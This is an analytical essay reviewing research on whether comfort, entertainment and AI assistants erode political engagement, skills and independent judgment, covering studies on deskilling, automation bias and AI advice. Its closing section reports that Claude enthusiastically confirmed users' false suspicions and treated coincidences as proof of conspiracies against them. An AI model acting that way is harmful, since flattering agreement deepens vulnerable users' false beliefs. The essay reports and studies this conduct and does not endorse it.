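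Welzel measured this in *Freedom Rising* (2013) with an index of *emancipative values*, based on twelve questions from the World Values Survey, which researchers have repeated in many countries since 1981. Respondents say, for example, whether children should learn independence or obedience, whether women have the same right to a job as men, whether divorce can be justified, and whether giving people more say in government should be a priority. People in richer and better-educated countries tend to score higher, and young people usually score higher than old people. People with higher scores are also more likely to sign petitions and join peaceful demonstrations, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that prosperity makes citizens docile.

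Critics question whether valuing freedom leads people to build democracies, since people might instead come to value freedom because they live in a democracy. Sirianne Dahlum and Carl Henrik Knutsen, in *Democracy by Demand?* (2017), found no robust evidence that such values lead to democracy after allowing for lasting differences between countries. Welzel, Inglehart and Stefan Kruse replied that year that this method was unsuitable for values that change slowly over generations. José Alemán and Dwayne Woods (2016) questioned the index itself, because the same answers may mean different things in different countries.

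For the comfort argument, whether security fosters emancipative values matters more than whether those values foster democracy, and the evidence for both is mostly correlational. The oil-rich Gulf states are a difficult case because many of their citizens have long been secure and prosperous but have scored low on these values. Inglehart and Welzel reply that oil money does not bring the education and varied work through which people learn to make their own choices. This is plausible, but it partly supports the critics of comfort, because it implies that security alone may not be enough and that people also need practice in making decisions.

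One randomised experiment supports a narrower version of the claim. Gustavo Bobonis, Paul Gertler and colleagues arranged for households in the dry north-east of Brazil to get water tanks, and reported the results in *Vulnerability and Clientelism* (2022). Local politicians there often exchange favours, such as medicine or a delivery of water, for votes. Having their own water made households less dependent on these politicians. They asked for fewer private favours and were less likely to vote for the sitting mayor.

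A comfort's political effect probably depends on whether it gives people more control over their lives or distracts them from how little control they have. This would explain why water tanks made people in Brazil less loyal to those in power, while West German television made East Germans more loyal. The tanks removed a reason to obey politicians, whereas television left East Germans just as dependent on the state for their jobs and flats and made that dependence easier to put up with.

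Neither result shows that comfort destroys the wish for freedom. The East German emigration figures come closest to showing this, but someone may stay because life has become tolerable and still want free elections. Kern and Hainmueller did not ask about that wish directly, and an official survey under a dictatorship could hardly have asked about it.

### Whether a ruler has to plan it

Huxley's rulers designed their citizens' pleasures, but none of the television cases began with such a plan. East Germany's leaders at first thought West German television would turn people against them. After they built the Berlin Wall in 1961, party youth squads pulled down hundreds of roof aerials that pointed west. The campaigns were so unpopular that the party soon gave them up.

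By the late 1980s, the East German government's main problem was people who could not get West German television. Kern and Hainmueller describe how residents of the town of Weissenberg illegally put up a satellite dish. When officials ordered them to remove it, the mayor and the local party pleaded that people had become much more content and had withdrawn all their applications to emigrate. The mayor and the local party wanted to keep the dish, so they had a reason to exaggerate. But such reports reached the party's leaders, who lifted nearly all restrictions on private dishes in August 1988.

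In Italy, Berlusconi seems to have had no political plan when he built his network, Mediaset. He and several associates said he did not think of entering politics until 1992 or 1993, and Mediaset had taken over most of its early transmitters from small local stations. The American Economic Association's *Entertainment and the rise of populism* (2019) likewise points out that nothing in the programmes of the 1980s suggested propaganda. He did have political help, however. After judges ordered the seizure of his transmitters, his ally Bettino Craxi's government issued a decree in his favour.

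China is the clearest case of a government keeping citizens passive on purpose, though it relies less on force than one might expect. Chen and Yang note that it could block censorship-avoiding tools much more thoroughly. It interrupts some of the cheaper ones at sensitive times, such as the annual meeting of the national legislature, and leaves most people with little reason to look for them. They also calculated that if every student were given free access and encouraged to read foreign news, enough would do so for the whole student population to become informed. A government that depends on its citizens' lack of curiosity has a reason to maintain it.

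Entertainment can therefore weaken political interest or make an unfree life more tolerable without a ruler planning it. But someone who notices this effect can keep the entertainment going or, as Berlusconi did after 1991, add news to channels that people already like.

### Companion chatbots and assistants that answer political questions

Companion chatbots, which people talk to for company or fun, are the AI products most like Italian television in the 1980s because they are pleasant, take up hours, and rarely bring up public affairs. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Cathy Mengying Fang et al., 2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day ended up lonelier and spent less time with other people. The researchers assigned the kind of conversation but not the amount of use, so lonely people may simply have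 talked to it more. If chatbots replace human company, the Italian results on association membership become more relevant, because people often join a club or a union when somebody they know asks them to.

An assistant that answers political questions is less like television. Lennart Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, surveyed 2,499 people in Britain about the 2024 general election. About 13 per cent of eligible voters had used conversational AI in the week before the election to look for information relevant to their vote. In randomised trials with 2,858 people, those who discussed political issues with an AI system learned as much as those who searched the internet themselves.

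The researchers in these trials told participants what to find out, so the results show what happens when people ask. The behaviour of the Beijing students suggests that many people will not ask unless something prompts them, however easy asking is. An assistant may therefore widen gaps in political knowledge, as cable did in Prior's research. A woman who follows politics can have a pension reform explained to her, while a neighbour who uses the same assistant for recipes and holiday plans may never hear about the reform. The three networks at least put the news in front of both of them. An assistant could do the same by mentioning, unprompted, that a local election is a week away, but its makers would have to decide that users want to know.

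The older Italian viewers got used to Mediaset through quiz shows and soap operas and later trusted it for news, which is another reason not to treat entertainment and information as separate. Someone who likes an assistant because it is funny and helps with the shopping may also trust it when she asks about a candidate. Unlike a television viewer, she can question the answer she gets, but she would already be in the habit of going to the assistant first.

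It is much less clear whether AI use affects what citizens do. Luettgau and colleagues measured knowledge, and Fang and colleagues measured loneliness and social contact, but neither study measured whether people later voted, went to a meeting or complained to their council. Researchers could find out by randomly giving some people a year's subscription to a companion chatbot, others an assistant that occasionally mentions local decisions, and others neither. In the United States, they could check turnout against public voting records instead of asking people whether they voted. They would also need to include children or follow people for a long time, because the Italians who lost interest in politics were under ten when the channels arrived, and the effect showed only after they had grown up.

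## Whether AI help weakens skill and persistence

The argument about effort depends on the claim that people get worse at what they stop doing for themselves. Researchers can test this by giving people AI help, taking it away and seeing how well they manage. People who then do poorly may have lost a skill, which is called deskilling, or they may never have gained one that others learned by practising. Some medical educators now call the second problem *never-skilling*. Most of the experiments so far are about never-skilling, although people often cite them as proof that AI makes users lose skills they had.

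### Fractions with and without a chatbot

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, which started with ones like 5/6 − 1/3 and got harder. About half had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems. The researchers had already given GPT-5 each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for skipping or answering incorrectly.

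People who had used the AI solved 57 per cent of the last three problems, compared with 74 per cent for the control group. They also skipped more of the problems, 20 per cent compared with 11 per cent.

The true gaps are probably smaller. Liu and colleagues left out anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, because they wanted to study people who could do basic fractions. But people with the AI could pass that test by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check together removed 26 per cent of the control group and only 3 per cent of the AI group. So some people who couldn't do fractions stayed in the AI group and brought down its final score.

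The second experiment, with 667 people, fixed this by giving everyone three easy problems before the AI appeared and using the results to decide whom to exclude. The control group also had a sidebar, with worked solutions they had already seen, which they lost when the AI group lost the AI. This time the AI group solved 71 per cent of the final problems and the control group 77 per cent. The AI group skipped 10 per cent and the control group 7 per cent, but that difference could easily be chance. The six-point gap in problems solved is a fairer estimate of the average effect than the 17-point gap in the first experiment.

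### Asking for answers and asking for hints

Results within the AI group differed widely by how people said they had used the AI. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65 per cent of the final problems. The 27 per cent who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, almost the same as the control group. People who asked for answers also skipped 13 per cent of the problems, compared with 5 per cent for those who asked for hints.

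People chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have been less interested from the start. All the groups had done about equally well on the three easy problems, which counts against a large difference in ability. But the remaining 12 per cent, who said they had not used the AI at all, solved 89 per cent of the final problems. They cannot have learned anything from the AI, so they were probably more motivated or better at fractions than the average person in the control group.

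However, self-selection cannot explain the six-point gap between the full groups, because the researchers assigned people to them at random. If the whole loss fell on the people who asked for answers, they would have lost about 10 points each on average. They trailed the control group by 12 points, so in that case self-selection may account for only a small part of their poor result.

It is less clear that the people who copied answers lost anything. The control group had just done 11 fraction problems by hand and had seen the correct solution whenever they made a mistake. One of the three final problems repeated one of these. People who copied answers had missed most of this practice. Their solve rate was 11 points lower on the final problems than on the easy ones at the start, while the control group's hardly changed. But the final problems were harder, so the most likely explanation is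 that the control group improved with practice and the people who copied did not.

### Whether people stop trying

Missed practice is a weaker explanation for the result of the third experiment, which tested reading comprehension. Participants answered five questions about pairs of short texts, with or without GPT-5, and then three more without AI. Among the 168 people analysed, those who had used GPT-5 got 76 per cent of the final questions right, compared with 89 per cent for the control group. Reduced effort seems a more likely explanation, because an adult can learn little about reading from five practice questions.

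The AI group skipped 8 per cent of these questions and the control group 1 per cent. Liu and colleagues counted an answer given in under five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the texts in that time. But each participant had three questions, so these percentages come to roughly 20 skipped questions in the AI group and two or three in the control group, which is not much evidence about persistence.

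Liu and colleagues suggest that people who get answers in seconds start to find ordinary work slow, and that people who never struggle don't find out what they are capable of. Their experiments did not test either explanation. Participants may instead have been annoyed at losing a useful tool, and because their pay did not depend on their answers, they had much less reason to keep going than a student who needs to pass an exam. Researchers could test these alternatives by warning participants that the AI will disappear, or by paying them for correct answers.

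### A plain chatbot and a guided tutor in school

A school experiment gives stronger evidence that the assistant's design matters, because researchers, not users, chose which assistant each student got. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports on nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. The experiment ran in about fifty classrooms in autumn 2023, over four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost, a psychology news site. Some students practised with GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Others had GPT Tutor, which used guidance from teachers and gave hints instead of answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. A control group had only textbooks and notes.

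During practice, students with GPT Base did 48 per cent better than the control group, and those with GPT Tutor did 127 per cent better. In the exam that followed, which they took without AI, students who had used GPT Base scored 17 per cent lower than the control group. This is a relative figure, so an average mark of 30 would fall to about 25. Students who had used GPT Tutor did about as well as the control group.

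Students who used GPT Tutor therefore avoided most of the harm but did not end up better at math, even though they did far better on the practice work. A teacher who saw only that work would have badly overestimated how much they had learned.

Some of the harm from GPT Base may have come from its wrong answers, since it was correct only about half the time. Newer models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics. But Liu and colleagues gave their assistant the correct solutions and still found a loss, so accuracy alone does not prevent the harm.

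### Programmers learning a new tool

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. Shen and Tamkin report this as a 17 per cent difference, but 4.15 out of 27 is about 15 per cent. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant, sometimes several minutes on a single question.

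Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted people by how they had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it check and fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
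| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the scores are only suggestive. They fit the difference between hints and answers in Liu and colleagues' experiment. They also suggest that time alone does not produce learning, because the people who had the assistant fix their code took the longest and learned the least. People who typed out the AI's code by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it.

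The control group probably learned more because they made more mistakes. A typical member ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group, and had to work out what had gone wrong. The groups' quiz scores differed most on questions about finding errors. This is a concern for companies that expect people to supervise AI-written code, since supervisors need that skill most. Bainbridge had a similar worry about factory operators who never ran the plant by hand.

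In the first pilot study, 35 per cent of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. In the next, about a quarter did so despite stricter warnings. The participants were paid online workers with little reason to care about Trio, but their behaviour supports the premise that many people take the easier way when they can.

### Study time and what students remember

Laboratory studies cannot show how students use AI at home. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this use in ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform with more than four million students a year. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot and answer in seconds, with problems that require drawing a line on an interactive graph, which are much harder to complete with a chatbot. If students were using chatbots to avoid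 the work, the time they spent on word problems should have started to fall relative to graph problems after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

Over the next eleven quarters, the relative time spent on word problems fell by 26.9 per cent among college students and 31.3 per cent among high-school students. It fell by 9 per cent in middle school and did not detectably change among fifth-graders (aged about ten). On a college placement test, only students who took it unsupervised sped up on word problems, so the decline does not simply reflect students getting faster at them.

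The evidence that students also learned less is weaker. On the supervised test, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25 per cent relative to graph problems. A student who would previously have had a 60 per cent chance of answering correctly would now have a chance of about 53 per cent. This estimate uses only 6,698 answers, and the true fall in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 44 per cent.

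On the unsupervised test, the odds of a correct answer rose by 85 per cent. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI use can explain both a fall in supervised scores and a rise in unsupervised ones. This seems too strong, because students who use a chatbot during an unsupervised test will score higher whatever has happened to their knowledge. The rise is therefore little evidence of why supervised scores fell. Those records begin in 2020, and students who took the test later had spent more of their school years in the pandemic. Missed lessons may have affected word problems more than graphs.

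Rismanchian and colleagues acknowledge that they never observed anyone using AI, and that they measured study time and tested memory in different groups of students. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. The records are good evidence that AI has changed how older students do their homework, but weaker evidence that they remember less as a result.

### Doctors who already had the skill

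Strictly speaking, AI can deskill only people who were good at something before it arrived. The best-known example is the tumour-detection study that Bengio and colleagues cite, *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, 2025). It covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel.

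In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 examinations they did without the software. The rate fell by six percentage points, which many reports of the study give as "6 per cent". Relative to the original rate, the fall was about 21 per cent, which could matter a great deal to patients.

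But comparing two periods cannot show that the software caused the fall, because anything else that changed between them could have caused it. The centres did 795 examinations in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, including those with the software, so the doctors may have been more hurried. The later patients may also have had fewer growths.

When doctors used the software, they found adenomas in about 25 per cent of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. In randomised trials, such software has usually increased detection. Something besides the doctors' skill had therefore probably changed, unless they had become less careful even with the software's help. A better study would introduce the software at different centres in random order, then compare how well doctors performed without it at centres that already had it and at centres still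 waiting for it, during the same months.

### Surveys and brain recordings

Surveys are much weaker evidence, though they have produced some of the most alarming figures. Michael Gerlich, in *AI Tools in Society* (2025), surveyed 666 people in Britain and reported a correlation of −0.68 between using AI tools and critical thinking. He relied largely on self-assessments. Even if those were accurate, the correlation could arise because people who dislike thinking hard use AI more.

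The same problem affects *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities. Students whose AI use was one standard deviation higher scored 0.66 standard deviations lower on reflection, such as noticing gaps in their understanding, and 0.41 lower on critical thinking. The students rated their own AI use and thinking habits. Choudhuri and colleagues describe a possible "cognitive debt cycle", in which AI use weakens these habits and weaker habits lead to more AI use. A single survey cannot show a cycle. They describe their results as associations and call for studies that follow students over time.

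Studies based on records of behaviour don't rely on people's assessments of themselves, but they can still leave the cause unclear. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. It tracked a "signature" in their practice records to study how AI affects learning. Among most users, a stronger signature went with slower improvement, but not among people on the rosters of two major international competitions. The same practice style may be a shortcut for some people and useful training for others, or the competitors may differ in ways unrelated to AI.

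For *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT recorded electrical activity in the brains of 54 people while they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connections between brain regions, and most of them could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written.

In a published comment on the study, Milos Stankovic and colleagues criticised its small sample, its analysis of the recordings and inconsistencies in how it reported the results. Only 18 people came back for the last session, in which some who had been using ChatGPT wrote without it. Those writers showed weaker brain connections than practised unaided writers, but they were also writing unaided for the first time in the experiment. Less brain activity is not harmful in itself, since adding up a bill with a calculator presumably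 takes less than doing it with a pencil.

### When AI tutoring helps people work alone

AI help can also improve people's ability to work without it. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes an experiment in which 274 people studied four areas of mathematics. Those who got help written by ChatGPT improved by 17 per cent, compared with 1.85 per cent for those who got no help. ChatGPT's help also produced larger gains than help written by human tutors, but the difference could have been due to chance.

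Gregory Kestin and colleagues, in *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (2025), found that AI tutoring had a benefit even compared with good teaching. They studied 194 physics students at Harvard, who had one lesson in class and another at home with an AI tutor. The students learned more from the tutor, and typically in less time. The researchers had told the tutor to reveal one step at a time and given it the correct solutions so that it would not make them up.

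In Nigeria, Martín De Simone and colleagues (2025) tested a six-week after-school programme in which secondary students used an AI assistant with guidance from teachers. The students did better than a control group on a test that included English. But the control group had no after-school programme, so the extra lessons may have helped as much as the AI.

The results of all these experiments depend partly on what the AI replaces. Students with nobody to ask may gain from almost any competent help, but it may hurt those who would otherwise have worked through the problems themselves. Timing probably matters too. Choudhuri and colleagues describe an earlier study of theirs in which software engineering students benefited when they asked AI to clarify an idea or get them past an obstacle after trying on their own, but ran into trouble when they used it at the start. A student who has already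 attempted a problem may therefore learn from a worked solution, even if one who copies it straight away learns little.

### What calculators did to arithmetic

Rismanchian and colleagues write that calculators made people more efficient without a comparable loss of knowledge, but they give no data for this. Older research mostly supports them. Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart's 1986 meta-analysis of 79 studies found that students who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally maintained or improved their pencil-and-paper skills. The exception was fourth grade, at about age nine or ten, when sustained use seemed to hold back average students' basic skills. Aimee Ellington's 2003 review of 54 studies also found no general loss of skill when students took tests without calculators.

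In most of these studies, teachers still taught arithmetic and the calculator was part of the lesson, so the results are encouraging but do not show that children can skip learning it. Those conditions are closer to GPT Tutor than to a student alone at home with a chatbot. The fourth-grade result also suggests that a tool may do more harm while a child is still learning the skill it replaces.

Calculators also leave judgment to the user, as Margondai and colleagues argue. Research on calculators may therefore apply only to students who use a chatbot for the arithmetic and do the rest themselves.

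### How long the effects last and how far they spread

These studies show that people who let AI do a task can do worse at it within minutes of losing access to the AI. They do not show a lasting loss of general reasoning. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, Shen and Tamkin within about an hour, and Bastani and colleagues in the same session as the practice.

In *ChatGPT as a Cognitive Crutch* (2025), André Barcaui randomly assigned undergraduates to study a topic with or without ChatGPT and gave them a surprise test about six weeks later. Those who had used ChatGPT got 57.5 per cent of the answers right, compared with 68.5 per cent for the others. This suggests that gaps in learning can last for weeks, but it does not show that the students who used ChatGPT would find the next topic harder to learn.

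Nobody yet knows whether small effects build up with daily use or wear off. Someone who skips a problem just after losing her AI assistant may be back to normal ten problems later, but Liu and colleagues gave people only three. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combined the results of many studies, found that the effect of AI did not differ significantly between short and long periods of use. That gives no sign of growing harm, but it is only weak evidence that duration makes no difference. None of these experiments measured how quickly people recover with practice. If a programmer can learn Trio properly in an afternoon once she needs it, relying on AI at first did her very little harm.

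There is even less evidence on whether the effects spread from one task to another. The experiments tested people on the same kind of task they had done with AI, so the results don't show whether someone was only out of practice at fractions or had become worse at thinking in general. A loss of persistence would be the most likely effect to spread, because a person who gives up easily on one task may also give up easily on others.

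Long-term evidence may emerge slowly because schools and employers mostly see finished work. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that existing records show how people use the skills they have much better than they show whether newcomers are gaining those skills. The paper does not claim that current evidence proves AI is eroding learning at scale. If AI were eroding learning, a company might not notice until its experienced staff retired, because junior employees could use AI to produce good work in the meantime.

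## Whether people hand over their judgment to AI

People who still have a skill may stop using it when an assistant offers an answer. To find out how often this happens, some researchers secretly make some of the assistant's answers wrong and see who catches the mistakes. Those who do are still thinking for themselves, but people who repeat the mistakes may not be.

### Puzzles with an unreliable assistant

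Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments of this kind, with a total of 1,372 people and 9,593 answers. They adapted the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents, because with a 10-cent ball the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20.

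In the first experiment, 359 people tried seven puzzles in a laboratory. A third worked alone, and the rest had a chat window with GPT-4o, which they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made GPT-4o give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation either way.

People working alone solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. When the assistant was set to be right, people who had it solved 71.0 per cent, 25 percentage points more. When it was set to be wrong, they solved 31.5 per cent, 14 points less than people working alone (15 in the paper's abstract).

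People with the assistant also rated their confidence higher, at 77 out of 100 on average compared with 65 for those working alone, even though about half of the assistant's answers were wrong. In the third experiment, which asked about confidence after every puzzle, people were about as sure of themselves when the assistant was wrong as when it was right. This is a problem because people usually decide whether to check something by how sure they feel.

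### Where the 80 per cent figure comes from

In the first experiment, participants followed the assistant on 79.8 per cent of the puzzles where it was set to be wrong and they chose to open the chat. People often cite this research as showing that users accept 80 per cent of an AI's wrong answers, but that figure excludes the puzzles on which participants did not open the chat. They opened it on 52.8 per cent of the puzzles where the assistant was set to be wrong, so they followed a wrong answer on about 42 per cent of those puzzles (0.528 × 0.798). Across all three experiments, participants followed the assistant on 73.2 per cent of the puzzles where they consulted it and it was wrong.

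Even the 42 per cent overstates how many answers the assistant changed. People working alone got 54 per cent of the puzzles wrong, and the assistant gave the tempting wrong answer, so many of those who followed it would probably have made the same mistake anyway. The 14-point fall in accuracy is a better measure of its influence. If that fall came entirely from puzzles on which people opened the chat, the assistant turned a right answer into a wrong one on about 27 per cent of those (14.3/0.528), which is still a lot.

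It is also hard to tell from an answer how much thought went into it. Shaw and Nave count it as cognitive surrender whenever someone followed a wrong answer from the AI. But a person may have read the explanation, thought about it and found it convincing, since these puzzles are designed to make the wrong answer look right. Their count also misses anyone who copied a correct answer without reading it.

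### Time pressure, payment and feedback

In the second experiment, all 485 participants had the assistant, and about half had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. Shaw and Nave expected the time limit to make people rely on the assistant more. The limit did not make them open the chat more often, and those who opened it followed wrong advice at about the same rate, 72 per cent with the limit and 75 per cent without. A pooled analysis of all three experiments did suggest that rushed people were less likely to reject a wrong answer and then solve the puzzle, but the estimate is imprecise.

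The assistant helped people in a hurry when it was right. Rushed participants who used it at least twice solved 71 per cent of the puzzles it got right, whereas people with unlimited time and no assistant solved 47 per cent.

In the third experiment, about half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and found out after each puzzle whether they had been right. When they consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they rejected its advice 42 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the other participants. They still followed most of the bad advice, but they also followed good advice slightly more often than the others did, so they were better at telling good advice from bad and not just more suspicious.

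The same people got both payment and feedback, so the experiment cannot show which of the two helped. Outside a laboratory, people often have a reason to be right but no quick feedback. For example, a woman who lets an AI assistant choose her pension fund may not find out for thirty years whether it chose well.

In the second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants used the assistant once or not at all, and they did about as well as people without it. Across the experiments, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test or on need for cognition, the questionnaire about enjoying effortful thought, were misled less by wrong answers. Those who said they trusted AI were misled more. However, they answered the trust questions after the puzzles, so some may have reported more trust because they had just relied on the assistant.

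### Surrender or sensible trust

Shaw and Nave say that cognitive surrender is not always irrational, because people can do well by deferring to a system that is better than they are. Their first experiment gives some support to this. The assistant was right about half the time, slightly more often than people working alone. Averaging across the puzzles it got right and those it got wrong, people who had the assistant solved about 51 per cent, compared with 46 per cent for people who did not.

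The benefit disappeared when people tried harder. In the third experiment, participants who received payment and feedback solved 64 per cent of the puzzles when working alone and 63 per cent when working with the assistant.

Ordinary assistants are much more reliable than this one on short puzzles. Someone who has had hundreds of good answers from ChatGPT has a reason to trust the next one. If she would get 70 per cent of her questions right alone and her assistant gets 95 per cent right, always copying it would cut her mistakes from 30 in every 100 questions to 5.

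That is a good policy if the questions are all alike. It is worse if the 5 mistakes are about her medication, or all fall in a subject where the assistant is much less reliable than usual. In those cases, she needs to trust it less on some questions than on others. The confidence results are more worrying than the 80 per cent figure because they suggest that people did not notice when they should have been less trusting.

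### Willingness to say "I don't know"

Sensible trust also includes recognising when neither you nor the assistant knows the answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. They asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and always let them decline to answer. They chose questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

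In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for those who could consult it. The result was similar when the AI's answer appeared automatically, as summaries now do in search engines. Across the experiments in which people weren't paid for accuracy, those without AI got 27.5 per cent of the questions right, compared with 9.2 per cent for those with it. The people with AI must therefore have given up some answers they would have got right, as well as guessing when they didn't know. In the experiment that measured confidence, people's confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 with AI.

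Financial incentives made people slightly more willing to decline questions. In one experiment, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Those with AI still declined only 2 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for those without it. Their answers imply that those with AI lost an average of about 38 cents over the six questions, compared with 8 cents for those without it. In another experiment, which reminded people of the payments before every question, payment raised the share of questions declined from 2 to 8 per cent with AI, and from 32 to 41 per cent without it.

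People without AI were also too willing to guess. If a right answer earns as much money as a wrong one loses, answering makes money on average only when a person is more likely to be right than wrong. Those without AI who could lose money rated their confidence at 38 out of 100 on average, yet they answered nearly four-fifths of the questions.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that relying on the AI cannot have been sensible delegation, since its advice was usually wrong. This does not follow, because a reasonable decision can turn out badly. Participants had not been warned that the advice was poor, and people also stop saying "I don't know" after looking up a fact in a normally reliable encyclopedia. It would be much more worrying if people kept answering after they learned how often the AI was wrong. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test advice that is usually right. They also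 found that several newer models answered most of these questions correctly.

### Checking a machine's work

Many jobs now involve checking what an AI has produced. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people in the United States to check ten greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The researchers presented the figures as an AI's work, but had prepared them themselves and made some of them wrong. Half of the participants only had to mark the wrong figures. The others also had to type in the right ones, and they marked fewer of the errors.

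The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this result as an example of the mental shortcuts that lead to automation bias. However, the people who had to type in the right figure also made fewer unnecessary corrections, and their overall accuracy was 68 per cent, compared with 66 per cent in the other group. The extra work made people correct less often, whether or not a correction was needed.

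Understanding the task made a bigger difference. People caught 82 per cent of spelling mistakes, such as confused digits, but only 31 per cent of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. Shaw and Nave's experiment combined payment with feedback, so the feedback may have helped more than the payment, although the tasks were also very different.

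Beck and colleagues found that people who liked AI missed more errors. Their study is better evidence about trust than Shaw and Nave's because it asked about attitudes a week before the task, though only 1,230 participants answered that survey. But everyone in the experiment saw figures with an AI label, so it cannot show whether people defer more to a machine than to a colleague.

People seem to defer less when they give their own answer first. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants made an identification and then saw AI advice. Members of the public switched to wrong advice 9.0 per cent of the time, and cadets at the US Military Academy 3.9 per cent. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged tissue images before and after seeing AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent, they dropped a correct judgment for the AI's wrong one. In another 29, the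 AI's advice led them to correct a mistake.

The gap between 7 per cent and 80 per cent is partly due to how the researchers counted. The 560 assessments include cases where the AI was right or agreed with the expert, whereas Shaw and Nave's figure covers only cases where the assistant was wrong and people had asked for its help. The experts' rate would be higher than 7 per cent if it covered only assessments in which wrong advice contradicted a correct first judgment.

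Experts may still be harder to mislead in their own work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias, or none, in the seven studies it reviewed that had experts do realistic tasks. Several of the studies that found the bias paid online workers to judge things they knew little about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Those workers had little reason to check the advice carefully.

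### Conversations about personal life

Researchers can tell when an assistant has misled someone about a puzzle because the puzzle has a right answer, but this is much harder when a woman asks whether to leave her husband. Sharma and colleagues looked for three kinds of distortion in conversations with Claude, one for each part of their definition of situational disempowerment. In *reality distortion*, the assistant may confirm a user's false belief that her colleagues are spying on her. In *value judgment distortion*, she may accept the assistant's verdict on whether she is a good person in place of her own. In *action distortion*, she may let the assistant decide what to say in a breakup message, and send something that goes against her values.

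They rated the potential for each from none to severe. The potential for value judgment distortion is mild if a user occasionally asks the assistant's opinion on a question of values, and severe if she says she trusts only its ethical guidance.

Sharma and colleagues explain the difference between potential and actual harm by comparing an AI assistant to a doctor. A doctor controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about the illness, which creates the potential for disempowerment. Whether the patient is worse off depends on how the doctor uses that power.

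The 1.5 million conversations took place between 12 and 19 December 2025. Severe potential for reality distortion was the most common of the three severe types, at 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The researchers estimate that at that rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations.

The rate varied widely by topic. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software, which made up about 40 per cent of the total. The researchers looked at each conversation separately, so these rates don't show what share of people had such a conversation. Someone who talks to Claude about her marriage every evening has hundreds of conversations a year.

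The false beliefs usually started with users, who asked Claude to confirm something they already suspected. Claude agreed enthusiastically, and the users then built further claims on its answer. In some conversations, Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof that people were conspiring against the user.

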